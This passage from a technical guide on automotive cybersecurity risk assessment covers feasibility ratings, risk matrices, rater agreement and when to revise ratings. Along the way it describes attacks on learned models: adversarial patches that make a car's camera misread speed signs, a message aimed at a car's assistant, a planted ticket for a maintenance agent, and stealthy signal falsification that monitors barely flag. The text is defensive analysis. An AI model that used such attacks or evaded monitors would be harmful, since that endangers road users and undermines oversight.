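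With the other inputs unchanged, each higher controllability class raises the safety risk by one level, up to the top of the scale. An attack in the easiest class that could kill someone in one car has a risk of 5 if drivers can normally avoid the accident, and "7+" if they can't influence it at all. Henniger and colleagues consider a 7+ risk unlikely to be acceptable.

For the road sign attack, EVITA gives a higher risk if the driver has handed over control than if the driver is watching the road, while the ISO/SAE matrix rates both cases 5. The drawback of using controllability is that the driver's chance of recovering depends on the situation, which the attacker may be able to choose. An analyst who uses it should therefore assume the worst place where the attack would work, such as a sign just before a blind bend.

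Aviation guidance, published as DO-356A in the United States and ED-203A in Europe, sets the greatest acceptable ease of attack for each severity class. An attack that could cause a catastrophe is acceptable only at the lowest level of ease, while less severe effects allow easier attacks. If a carmaker applied this rule to the sign reader, raising the attacker's effort from 8 to 20 points would not be enough, because feasibility would still be low and the rule requires very low. On the ISO/SAE matrix, however, the same improvement lowers the risk from 5 to 3.

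The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on medical devices already in use classifies the risk from a vulnerability as controlled or uncontrolled by comparing the vulnerability's exploitability with the severity of the possible harm to patients.

### Targeted feasibility and assurance levels

The automotive document ISO/SAE PAS 8475 will introduce a similar way to set targets. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes targeted attack feasibility (TAF) as the rating an attack should have after the developer has applied security measures. Lightman (2025), in *Overview of PAS 8475*, gives the example of a carmaker that orders a component to go behind a secure gateway. The carmaker asks for TAF 1, meaning the measures must reduce the attack path's feasibility to medium. The supplier can work to this target without seeing the carmaker's architecture.

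For a sign-reading camera that starts at 8 points, a target of medium feasibility requires the easiest attack to score at least 14 points, and a target of low requires at least 20. The contract should also state how the supplier must show that the target is met. Otherwise the supplier could meet it by switching to the attack-vector approach and rating the patch as a physical attack.

PAS 8475 also covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which set how thoroughly a team designs, checks and tests a product. A high CAL means that the team has worked carefully, not that attacks are difficult. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) describes how the level depends on the impact rating and the attack vector. Lightman explains that the level should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time. That is a sensible reason to leave out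 feasibility, which can change within a week when someone publishes a tool.

The attack vector is stable but a poor guide to attacks on cameras. Breier and Hou report that the example in the current standard assigns CAL 2, the second-lowest of four levels, to a physical attack with severe impact. A team that classifies the road-sign patch as physical would therefore do less checking on a model that could kill someone. The draft of PAS 8475 reduces the four levels to three, but the problem remains if the team still has to choose an attack vector for light.

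PAS 8475 has missed its planned publication date of early 2026. DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou described the document as under publication in October. Teams can already write targets into contracts, but they should not claim conformity with a draft. TAF is due to appear only in an informative annex, so it will remain optional.

### Why feasibility is not a failure probability

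Safety engineers can multiply the probability of a random fault by the probability of a dangerous situation if the two are independent, but this does not work for attacks because attackers choose the time and place. Suppose a model misreads one 30 sign in 10 million as 80, and a child is crossing on one in 1,000 of the occasions when a car passes such a sign. If the two are independent, they can be expected to coincide once in 10 billion passes. Neither probability applies once an attacker puts a patch on a sign outside a school, because the patch makes a misreading more likely and children cross there more often.

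Attackers also adapt to defences. If engineers add a filter that removes 90 percent of random disturbances, they can expect about a tenth as many failures. But a filter that removes 90 percent of published adversarial patches may not reduce successful attacks, because the attacker can switch to one of the others.

Once a patch works, attackers can repeat the attack on every car with the same model. Henniger and colleagues note that repeating it takes less effort than the first attack, although their method scores the two together.

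EVITA uses the word "probability" for how likely an attempted attack is to succeed, because Henniger and colleagues assume that someone will attempt any possible attack that promises even a small benefit. Unger and colleagues avoid the word because nobody can calculate the feasibility rating statistically. If a form has only a probability field, the analyst should enter the feasibility level in words. If the analyst converted "low" to 1 percent, a colleague could multiply it by a sensor's failure rate and get a meaningless product.

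Neither ISO/SAE rating accounts for the number of vehicles an attack can reach. A single death makes the impact severe, so an attack on one car and an attack on 100,000 cars can both get a risk value of 5. EVITA partly corrects this by raising the severity class when an attack harms people in several vehicles, from 3 to 4 for fatal injuries. Breier and Hou keep the impact rating unchanged and record "leverage", which is extended if, for example, the attacker gains something that works on other units. With extended leverage, the manufacturer needs stronger evidence before it claims that an attack is difficult.

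Recording reach separately seems better for learned models because reach varies so much between attacks. An adversarial patch on one sign affects the cars that pass it, while a poisoned update affects every car that installs it. Analysts should count reach only once, so if they use EVITA's higher severity class to account for it, they shouldn't raise the risk again for leverage.

### One risk value or two

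The differences between attacks and faults are a good reason to keep their risks separate. A combined value would mix a measured failure rate with a judgement about an attacker's effort. It could also hide a high risk. For example, averaging a low risk from mud with a high risk from patches would give the sign reader a medium risk, even though the easy attack would be no less dangerous. Separate values are also easier to update, since a newly published attack changes the security rating but not the sensor's failure rate.

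The case for one value is that the manufacturer has one product and one budget. Suppose the safety team wants a second camera to deal with dirt on the lens, and the security team wants a stored map to deal with patches. The map may also catch many of the misreadings that dirt causes. If each team considers only its own risks, the manufacturer may pay for both measures or choose only the camera. The camera does nothing about patches if it uses the same model. A joint value would show the map's full benefit. It would also fit the EU AI Act, whose definition of risk does not distinguish between accidental and deliberate harm.

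These advantages don't require a single number. The two teams can use the same damage scenarios and severity classes, keep separate risk values, and compare each measure's effect on both values. The product needs further work if either value is too high. This takes more meetings than using one combined value, but the teams don't have to invent a conversion between failures per hour and months of expert work.

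Sharing the damage scenarios also reveals conflicts between safety and security. For example, a safe shutdown is a good response to a broken sensor, but it gives an attacker an easy way to stop the car.

### Criticism of risk matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

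A risk matrix can rank one hazard above another that has a larger expected loss. Suppose a matrix divides both yearly probability and loss into two bands, with the limits at 50 percent and €500,000. Hazard A has a probability of 51 percent and a loss of €510,000, so it falls in the top band for both. Hazard B has a probability of 49 percent and a loss of €1 million, so it falls in the lower probability band and ranks below A. But the expected loss is about €260,000 for A and €490,000 for B.

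The same thing can happen in a TARA, although there is no expected loss to prove the ranking wrong. An attack that scores 13 points and causes serious injuries gets a risk value of 4, while one that scores 20 points and could kill people in thousands of cars gets 3. The first attack would therefore take priority over the second, which few people would choose.

Cox also warned that a matrix can do worse than random choice if frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. That pattern is plausible in a car, since manufacturers usually protect the most dangerous functions best. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to build attack trees and rated 101 threat scenarios for an example vehicle network. Feasibility was high for 2 of 22 severe scenarios, 14 of 35 major ones and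 2 of 44 moderate ones. It neither rose nor fell steadily with severity, so Cox's warning doesn't seem to apply to this network.

*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) criticises the arithmetic behind some matrices. The scheme it examines assigns numbers to likelihood and impact, multiplies them and divides the result by 4, a value the scheme treats as the tolerable risk without giving a reason. The numbers only rank the levels and don't measure how many times worse one is than the next. The ISO/SAE formula has the same problem, because it treats a death as exactly twice as bad as a moderate injury. Rounding the results to whole numbers mostly hides the problem, but it still affects comparisons between unrounded results.

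Defenders of matrices have proposed changes to them. In 2012, E. S. Levine recommended logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one before. In 2015, Nijs Jan Duijm suggested plotting probability and consequence on continuous scales, which removes the sudden jumps between cells. Neither change works for feasibility, because both require real quantities and feasibility isn't one. The closest equivalent is to write the attack-potential total next to the rating, so that readers can see when an attack is one point away from the next level.

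A more basic defence of the matrix is that it only has to sort a long list of attacks so that a team knows where to start, and that everyone can follow how it does so. This is a fair reason to use a matrix for a first sorting, but a weak one for deciding that an attack needs no treatment, because that decision can depend on a single point in the scoring.

### When most attacks rate high

Many attacks on learned models rate high, including the printed patch (8 points), the message to a car's assistant (4) and the planted maintenance ticket (0). If nearly every attack on a list rates high, the risk value depends only on severity. Yang and colleagues' 101 scenarios show how much information this removes:

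| Risk value | Scenarios with their actual ratings | Scenarios if feasibility were always high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 18 | 35 |
| 3 | 17 | 44 |
| 2 | 31 | 0 |
| 1 | 33 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues consider scenarios with a risk value of at least 3 worth checking in a penetration test. With the actual ratings, 37 scenarios qualify. If feasibility were rated high for every scenario, all 101 would qualify, and the matrix would no longer help to choose among the 22 with the highest risk value.

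Attacks in the ISO/SAE high band are not all equally easy, so severity alone is not enough to rank them. EVITA splits this band, with totals up to 9 in the easiest class and totals from 10 to 13 in the next. The maintenance agent's strong filter brings the total to 10, so it would lower the risk under EVITA but not on the ISO/SAE matrix.

A team that has to keep the ISO/SAE ratings can still order the attacks within each risk value. It could start with those that reach the most units, then those that people can't control, then those with the lowest totals. This order is a judgement, but the team can write it down before seeing the results. Within a risk value of 5, the planted ticket would come before the patch if a supplier had sold the same agent to hundreds of plants.

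### Adjusting risk for detection

ud din and Ahmed, whose simulated attack pushed a car out of its lane while intrusion detectors noticed almost nothing, proposed a change to the formula in November 2026. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, they multiply by an evasion factor:

R = 1 + I × F × E

E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag. The best monitor flagged 2.4 percent of samples during the stealthy attack that needs no design data, so E is about 0.98. These are the results for the attacks that caused a lane departure:

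| Attack | Original risk | Undetected share (E) | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, without design data | 5 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, with design data | 3 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Holding the signal at one value | 5 | 0.34 | 2.35 |
| Replaying old values | 5 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
| Sending random values | 5 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Blocking the signal | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The adjusted values separate five attacks that all had a risk of 5, so a manufacturer can see which attacks its monitors miss. But the formula assumes that detecting an attack prevents the harm, and the simulation contradicts this. One monitor detected the blocked signal with no delay, yet the car still moved 1.02 metres off course and spent 1.02 seconds outside its lane. The formula gives this attack the lowest possible risk, even though ud din and Ahmed rate the departure as severe.

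The monitors only raised alarms, and the simulated car did not respond to them. Detection reduces harm only if:

detection time + response time < time until harm

Suppose a car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second and is 0.9 metres from the edge of its lane, which it reaches after 1.8 seconds. If a backup controller takes over within 0.3 seconds, the car drifts only 0.15 metres. If the car instead warns a driver who needs three seconds to react, it leaves the lane before the driver responds. The monitor is equally good in both cases, but only the backup controller justifies a lower risk rating.

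The time available to prevent harm differs greatly between products. A car that wrongly adopts a speed limit of 80 may need several seconds to reach a dangerous speed, so a map check that takes one second can still help. A conveyor can injure a worker's hand almost as soon as it starts.

E can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. The simulation takes 1,000 samples a second, and the best monitor flagged 79 percent of them during the replay attack. A car could probably recognise that attack within a fraction of a second, so the 21 percent of unflagged samples do not amount to a 21 percent chance of escaping detection. Even the stealthy attack may be easier to detect than E implies. Each learned detector raises about 10 false alarms a second in normal driving, and the most sensitive one raised about 24 alarms a second during the attack. A program that counted alarms over several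 seconds might detect the difference, but this would need testing because alarms often come in clusters.

A better factor would be the share of attacks that cause harm before the vehicle reaches a safe state. Testers could measure it by running each complete attack many times with the real response switched on. They would also have to check whether the response is the attacker's goal, since an attacker who wants lane keeping off succeeds if the car switches it off at the first alarm.

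Even a perfect factor would often leave the threat scenario's risk unchanged. Random values, replayed values, a constant value and the stealthy attack all falsify the same signal, so they are four paths in one threat scenario. If the scenario's risk is the highest adjusted risk among these paths, it is 4.91, which rounds to 5. An attacker who knows that the monitors catch replayed messages will use the stealthy attack instead.

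## Checking whether raters agree and how much assumptions matter

A finished TARA gives one feasibility rating for each attack path, but another analyst might have chosen a different one. If the impact is severe, each level of difference in the feasibility rating changes the risk value by one. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much analysts usually disagree and whether a small change in the assumptions would change the rating.

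### Reports from the car industry

*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a car-parts supplier's first months with ISO/SAE 21434. According to Breier and Hou's summary, the attack-potential approach gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. Greiner and colleagues propose modified scales. Their findings come from daily work rather than an experiment, so they are evidence that the problem exists but don't measure its size.

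*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces expert opinion on window of opportunity with a simulation. Its case study has one attacker and one target using Bluetooth, in two scenarios on UK motorways. Breier and Hou report that Kamtam and colleagues also criticise the window of opportunity factor for not distinguishing remote from physical attacks. A simulation gives every analyst the same result for the same inputs, but someone still has to choose the inputs. A Bluetooth model is also little help in rating an attack that uses a patch on a road sign, because radio range doesn't matter there.

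### How much CVSS users disagree

Better data on rater agreement are available for CVSS, whose exploitability metrics are used in one of the standard's three approaches. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate four weaknesses each under version 3.1 (*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023). They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everybody gives the same answer and about 0 if the answers look random.

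| Weakness | Metric | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious download in Google Chrome | Attack vector | network about 70%, local 30% | 0.33 |
| Malicious document in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | local about 60%, network 40% | 0.21 |
| Intercepted connection | Attack vector | network about 60%, adjacent nearly 30% | 0.75 |
| Malicious script in a link | User interaction | required 76% | 0.25 |
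| Malicious script stored on a website | User interaction | required 58% | 0.02 |

The coefficient is higher for the intercepted connection because network and adjacent are neighbouring levels. Choosing one over the other can still change an ISO/SAE feasibility rating from high to medium, as can the choice about user interaction.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same weaknesses again. Of these, 68 percent changed the severity rating of at least one, although the weaknesses had not changed. The survey may exaggerate how inconsistent raters are, because the participants worked alone from short descriptions. At work, 55 percent of them always or often have their scores reviewed by colleagues.

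Experience may not improve ratings much. According to Wunder and colleagues, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) had 73 participants rate 30 vulnerabilities and found that computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals. But the answers of the two more accurate groups also varied widely. Accuracy rose with years of work in that study, while Wunder and colleagues found no such effect. They also cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi with 384 participants, in which 38 percent of the ratings fell in a different severity class from the US National Vulnerability Database. The database can be wrong too, so this figure measures disagreement rather than error. FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), by the same German research group as the 196-person survey, asked about the newer version, but its results don't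 seem to be out yet.

### Agreement on attacks on learned models

No published study seems to have measured how well analysts agree on the feasibility of attacks on learned models. Breier and Hou haven't measured agreement for their hardware method either, and leave a study with independent teams to future work.

The closest measurement, in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), covers severity rather than feasibility. Eight people from universities and industry rated 25 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. They filled in the CVSS 4.0 metrics and ten factors for AI agents, and the researchers derived AIVSS severity bands from the answers. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92.3 percent of the time. Agreement was far higher than in the CVSS survey, but the raters had first practised on two examples, and a shared band can hide disagreement about single metrics. AIVSS also compresses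 scores at the top of its scale, which makes agreement on a band more likely.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60 percent of the controls and were within one level for 96.7 percent. Most of the disagreements concerned controls that were described in the documentation but left no separate evidence to inspect. In a feasibility rating, a one-level difference can change whether a risk needs treatment, so agreement within one level may not be enough.

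### A sensitivity check for a road-sign patch

A reviewer can find out how fragile a rating is without a second analyst. The reviewer lists the plausible levels for each factor, adds up every combination and looks at the resulting ratings. Suppose nobody has tested a certain camera against adversarial patches, and the team considers these levels plausible:

| Factor | Plausible levels | Points | Combinations of the other factors for which this one changes the rating |
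|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week, up to 1 month | 1, 4 | 12 of 24 |
| Expertise | proficient, expert | 3, 6 | 12 of 24 |
| Knowledge of the target | public, restricted, confidential | 0, 3, 7 | 15 of 16 |
| Window of opportunity | easy, moderate | 1, 4 | 12 of 24 |
| Equipment | standard, specialised | 0, 4 | 12 of 24 |

The total runs from 5 to 25, so all four ratings are possible. Of the 48 combinations, 17 rate high, 25 medium, 5 low and 1 very low. With a severe impact, the risk value could be anything from 2 to 5. (The counts are not probabilities, since some combinations are more plausible than others.)

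Knowledge of the target is the factor most worth investigating because it changes the rating in every case except the one where all the other factors are at their easiest level. If testers succeed with public information and a camera they bought, knowledge scores 0 and the total can't exceed 18, so the feasibility rating can only be high or medium.

The other four factors then matter equally, so the team can start with the easiest to settle. That is probably equipment, because the testers know what they used. If standard equipment was enough, seven of the eight remaining combinations rate high. The exception is an attack that needs an expert, up to a month and moderate access, which scores 14 and rates medium.

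If five weeks were also plausible, the team should investigate elapsed time first. Elapsed time could then score 17, which would make feasibility low or very low whatever the other levels were.

A range should cover only what the team doesn't know. If the levels in the range belong to different routes the attacker can choose between, the team should rate each route separately.

### Four ways to reduce disagreement

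The easiest way to reduce disagreement between raters is to record the attacker profile behind each rating. Two analysts may disagree only because one is picturing someone who invents an adversarial patch and the other someone who copies it. Breier and Hou include declared profiles among their review criteria, and require the profiles to cover the product's owner and someone who has bought a unit. Recording the profile doesn't help if the analysts have the same attacker in mind but disagree about how much skill the attack takes.

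Written anchors, which describe each level or give examples of it, address that problem. In the CVSS survey, participants who used the official documents while rating did better, but about 30 percent had never read them. Answers were close to random for the script stored on a website, even though the documents cover that case. A team should therefore put its anchors in the rating form, where analysts will see them as they rate.

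Practising with a scale can greatly improve agreement between raters. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored language models' answers about web attacks. Their agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.93–0.97 after calibration. On a second dataset, agreement after calibration was 0.72 and 0.74 for two batches by a related measure, but only 0.59 when a fourth expert checked the scores. A group may learn some habits during calibration that outsiders don't share.

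Having two analysts rate each attack independently reveals disagreements that remain despite the anchors. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts in seven groups ranked attack vectors. Individual opinions varied widely, but combining them gave a more consistent result. For a TARA, the two analysts should compare their levels for each factor, because different ratings can give the same total. For example, an expert with easy access and a proficient attacker with moderate access both score 7 for those two factors. Averaging the points also makes little sense, because knowledge ratings of 0 and 7 average to 3.5, which isn't a level. If the analysts can't agree, they should use the lower points until they have evidence. Double rating doubles the work, so it is best kept for attacks with major or severe impact.

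Reporting a range shows readers how uncertain the result is. According to the US standards agency NIST, CVSS has an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, but the ISO/SAE point table has no such margin. In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) also criticise existing methods for lacking a confidence factor, and propose quantifying how objective the experts are. A range for each factor seems more useful, because the team can see what to test. However, the risk matrix needs a single rating, and a team could pick the convenient end of the range. A sensible rule is to use the highest feasibility in the range until a test narrows it.

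### Ratings by language models and catalogues

Yang and colleagues tested their language-model system for TARAs in four automotive projects, where it identified 11 attack paths that penetration testing confirmed. They also compared its attack trees with experts' trees in six scenarios, including one for drones and one for ship navigation. The system's trees scored 105 percent higher for novelty and about 44 percent higher for matching the product's configuration, but were slightly more redundant.

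This is good evidence that the system can find real attacks that people overlook, but not that the feasibility ratings are right, because a confirmed attack may have been easy or very hard to carry out.

Even close agreement with experts' ratings would show only that the system can imitate them. Yang and colleagues adapt their models with TARA reports that experts selected, so the system may also learn those experts' mistakes. Experts can also agree with each other without matching other evidence. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) found only weak agreement between an expert ranking of language-model risks and recorded incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth by incidents, with an uncertainty range from fourth to eighteenth. Incident data don't measure difficulty, so the experts may still be right about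 how easy the attack is.

A better test would have the system predict the time, skill and equipment an attack needs before a laboratory tries it. Until someone runs such a test, a language model is most useful as an inexpensive extra rater that suggests paths for people to discuss. Repeated ratings from the same model are not independent.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* takes feasibility from the attack likelihood and required skill listed in CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. Analysts who choose the same entry will always agree. However, the entry contains nothing about the particular product, so a camera with a good patch filter would get the same rating as one without.

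### Signs of a poor rating

A reviewer should first check which point table the team used. For an attack that takes up to six months, Abouelnaga and Jakobs, among others, print 10 points instead of 17, and Röttgermann and colleagues print only 4. With the Röttgermann table, the score for a five-week attack is therefore 13 points lower.

The next sign is that one obstacle is scored under two factors. For example, missing design data might add points both for knowledge and for the experiments needed to recover that data. Breier and Hou's rule is that "each consideration enters once". But an obstacle can justifiably raise the scores for both expertise and time if an expert would need several weeks to overcome it.

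Each level that makes the attack look harder should refer to a test, a timesheet or a named document, so that a level with no evidence is easier to spot.

The hardest problem to prove is that someone chose a feasibility rating to get the risk value they wanted. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' survey described doing this with CVSS, "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector" to force a low score for a weakness. In a TARA, warning signs include totals of exactly 14, 20 or 25, a different rating approach for a single path, and levels that changed after the team saw the risk value. A team can make it harder to aim for a risk value by having analysts choose the factor levels before they know the impact rating. Similarly, the raters in *Beyond the Mandate* filled in the metrics without calculating a score or choosing a band.

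If an organisation treats only risks with a value of 3 or more, an attack with severe impact goes untreated only if its feasibility is very low. For the road-sign patch, one of the 48 combinations gives that rating, and it uses the hardest plausible level for every factor. A reviewer who sees such a patch rated at 25 points should ask for the evidence behind all five levels.

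## Revising ratings as attacks improve

A feasibility rating is valid only for the date the team made it. The points for elapsed time and expertise depend on what experts know at that date, so they can fall even if the product doesn't change. The team should therefore record the date and product version with each rating, and someone has to check later whether the rating still holds.

### First attackers and followers

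Breier and Hou score four attacks on control units that have no special protection. They compare the person who first develops each attack with a follower who has the published instructions:

| Hardware attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower in a workshop | Follower who is a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4: high | 3: high | 7: high | 13: high |
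| Briefly disturbing the supply voltage to get past an access check | 14: medium | 8: high | 12: high | 18: medium |
| Working out a key from power measurements | 14: medium | 8: high | 12: high | 18: medium |
| Disturbing a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27: very low | 11: high | 15: medium | 21: low |

For the pulse attack, publication cuts the time needed from up to six months (17 points) to up to a week (1 point). This 16-point drop would raise the rating to high for every total rated low and any total up to 29 rated very low. Anyone repeating the attack still has to be an expert, because the right position and timing differ for each target. For the voltage and power attacks, publication removes 3 points for time and 3 for expertise. Access then adds up to 10 points, which is how one pulse attack can get all four ratings.

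Only part of this applies to machine learning. Someone repeating a published hardware attack still needs specialised equipment, but a published attack on a learned model often comes with code that runs on an ordinary PC. If the publication includes a finished pattern, the rating can fall by much more than 16 points. For example, the tape pattern that took its inventor five weeks fell from 30 points for the inventor to 1 point for someone copying it.

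Published attack code usually targets a research model. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks for four commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign failed. A manufacturer can replace a model through a software update, which may make a published pattern useless, but it can't easily replace the chips in cars it has already sold.

Breier and Hou rate the follower by default because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for attack methods to spread. This default is sensible for learned models too. An analyst should add points for adapting public code only if tests show that the code fails on the product.

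### One attack at five dates

Suppose an attacker wants a car's camera to read an altered 30 sign as 80. The attack needs moderate access to the sign (4 points) and standard equipment (0). These scores are illustrative estimates made in hindsight, since the ISO/SAE table did not exist before 2021 and the researchers did not use it.

| Year | What researchers had shown | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Total, including access |
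|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | White-box attacks work on digital images | 19 | 6 | 11 | 40: very low |
| 2017 | Stop signs with large, visible changes fool a research detector | 17 | 6 | 11 | 38: very low |
| 2019 | Altered speed limit signs fool the classifier in a commercial car | 17 | 6 | 0 | 27: very low |
| 2024 | Two rebuilt sticker attacks work on one of four commercial cars | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14: medium |
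| 2026 | Query-only attacks fool commercial image services in about 20 queries | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8: high |

The total falls by 13 points between 2013 and 2019 without changing the rating. A further 13-point fall raises feasibility by two levels, entirely because the work now takes less than a month. A team would have had no warning of this change unless it had recorded the totals as well as the "very low" rating.

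The last two rows are the most debatable because the 2024 attacks hid signs instead of changing the number on them, and the image services in 2026 received files rather than views of a printed sign through a windscreen. A manufacturer with good test results for its own camera could justify more points. Without such results, and assuming severe impact, the risk value for a car that went on sale in 2019 would have risen from 2 to 5 in seven years.

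### When an attack becomes harder

Feasibility can also fall, as it did when a laboratory test raised the total for the sign-reading camera with a patch filter from 8 points to 14. The 14 points apply only to the version the laboratory tested. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the testers can first try their old patches on it, which takes little time. If any patch still works, the weakness remains. The new model may still be vulnerable even if they all fail, because an attacker would design new patches for it. The team should return the total to 8 points until a specialist has attacked the new version.

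Test results also lose value even if the product stays the same. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports a talk by Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium, who said that tests of biometric systems provide less assurance as attacks develop. Allgrove mentioned an online community of 45,000 users that shares instructions for feeding fake video into such systems. Ingenium has a commercial interest in repeat testing, but the argument is sound for any product whose attackers share methods.

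### What the standard and the regulation require

ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to keep looking for new threats after a vehicle goes on sale. Grimm (2026) describes the steps in *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*. The manufacturer chooses its sources, such as researchers, suppliers and repair records, and sets triggers, such as keywords, to filter the incoming information. Staff then look for weaknesses in what remains and decide whether an attacker could exploit them. If so, they assess the risk, then choose a countermeasure or accept the risk.

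The standard is less clear about what happens to existing ratings. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, point out that the standard only gives teams the option of updating threat scenarios, although UN Regulation No. 155 requires a current risk assessment. They propose that when a new weakness fits a known attack path, the team revises that path's feasibility and risk where necessary. Under their rule, a weakness that fits no known path means the team has overlooked a threat.

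They also criticise the standard for starting incident handling only as part of vulnerability handling. With learned models, an incident could easily happen before anyone finds the vulnerability. For example, a car may speed past a school long before anyone finds out that a patch caused it.

Ordinary monitoring can miss attacks on learned models. According to Grimm, companies relied mainly on vulnerability databases and suppliers in 2024. Databases listed 346 new automotive vulnerabilities in 2022, up from 26 in 2018. But a new way of making models misread signs may never get an entry, so the team also has to follow research papers and attack toolkit releases.

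Searching by keyword doesn't solve this problem either. Wang and colleagues did not say which car their two successful attacks were on, so a manufacturer that found the study by searching for its own model would still have to test the car.

### Review dates, triggers and expiry

Reviewing ratings on a fixed date is the easiest method to organise. The UN regulation already requires annual reports on monitoring, so a team can review its ratings at the same time. But a tool published the day after a review can leave a rating wrong for almost a year.

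Triggers allow faster revision. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the architecture or the attackers under consideration change, when the product gains a new key or security check, or when someone publishes an attack on a component family it uses. Song, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, recommend repeating the TARA before release too, as suppliers select hardware and software libraries during development.

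For learned models, a list of triggers could look like this:

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a tool or attack code | Time and expertise for the paths it could help with |
| Researchers describe a new class of attack | Whether the TARA includes a path for it |
| The manufacturer updates the model or a filter | Whether the old test results still apply |
| Someone attacks a comparable product | How much effort a follower would need |
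| A more capable AI system becomes available | Every path that relies on the attacker needing an expert |
| Used units become easy to buy | Knowledge of the target and window of opportunity |

Most events will not change a rating. Yang and colleagues rate an attack path by its hardest step, so under their method a new tool matters only if it makes that step easier. For the taped sign, a faster way to calculate patterns does not change the rating if the hardest step is getting any pattern past the camera's filter.

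Triggers fail if nobody notices the event, or if attacks improve too gradually for there to be one. An expiry date covers both cases. If nobody renews a rating before it expires, the team withdraws the points based on old tests. The product is then rated as easier to attack, which gives somebody a reason to repeat the test.

The work of renewing ratings is manageable because a path that already rates high needs no expiry date. The team could give a path with severe impact and 14 points an expiry date of six months, and one with 19 points a year. These periods are suggestions, and there is no good evidence yet on how quickly such ratings become outdated. Combining triggers with expiry dates seems best, with the annual review as a check on both.

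### Following attackers' posts and prices

Another way to keep ratings current is to adjust them automatically based on what attackers do in public. Oberti and colleagues developed the PSP framework, named after the company PUNCH Softronix and the Politecnico di Torino, for this purpose. It corrects attack-vector ratings with Twitter data and estimates how much money an attack could earn.

The framework adjusts ratings only for attacks that the vehicle's owner approves of, such as engine tuning. It keeps the standard ratings for attacks by strangers, since people seldom discuss those on social media. For the financial estimate, it calculates how much a seller of illegal devices could invest and still break even:

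investment = potential buyers × (price − cost per device) / number of sellers

In one example, the device disables the diesel particulate filter on excavators in Europe. It sells for €360, which leaves €310 after the cost of making it. With 1,406 potential buyers and three sellers, each seller could invest about €145,000. Oberti and colleagues conclude that the filter's protection should withstand an attacker who spends that much.

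The result is sensitive to rough inputs. With one seller instead of three, the investment would rise from €145,000 to about €436,000. The formula also estimates what an attack is worth rather than what it costs. Suppose drivers could buy a device that fools the camera checking whether they are watching the road. If a specialist could design it in 18 days at €1,000 a day, the work would cost €18,000. That is well below €145,000, which suggests that somebody will probably build the device, but the feasibility points should still be based on the 18 days.

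PSP is therefore more useful for deciding which ratings to review first than for changing them. Attackers could also distort its Twitter data with fake posts, which Oberti and colleagues want to address with better filtering. *Can social media shape the security of next-generation connected vehicles?* (Scarano, Mannella and colleagues, 2024) proposes SOCMATI, another social-media framework from the same university.

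### Rating for a 15-year service life

A car may stay on the road for 15 years, while attack methods can change within months. A manufacturer can prepare for this by requiring more points than the rating needs today. For example, if attacks on the camera must stay at low feasibility or below, the manufacturer could require 27 points instead of the minimum of 20.

This margin is easy to write into a supplier's contract, but a change in the rating of one factor can eliminate it. An attack that takes an expert five weeks, with public information, standard equipment and moderate access, scores 27 (17 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for access). If a new tool shortens the work to four weeks, the total falls to 14 and feasibility becomes medium.

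A margin large enough for the 16-point drop in the pulse attack would require a score of 36. An attack with public information, standard equipment and moderate access can score at most 31: 19 for taking more than six months, 8 for needing several kinds of expert and 4 for the access. A margin makes more sense where the points come from obstacles that publication doesn't remove, such as a secret that is different in every car.

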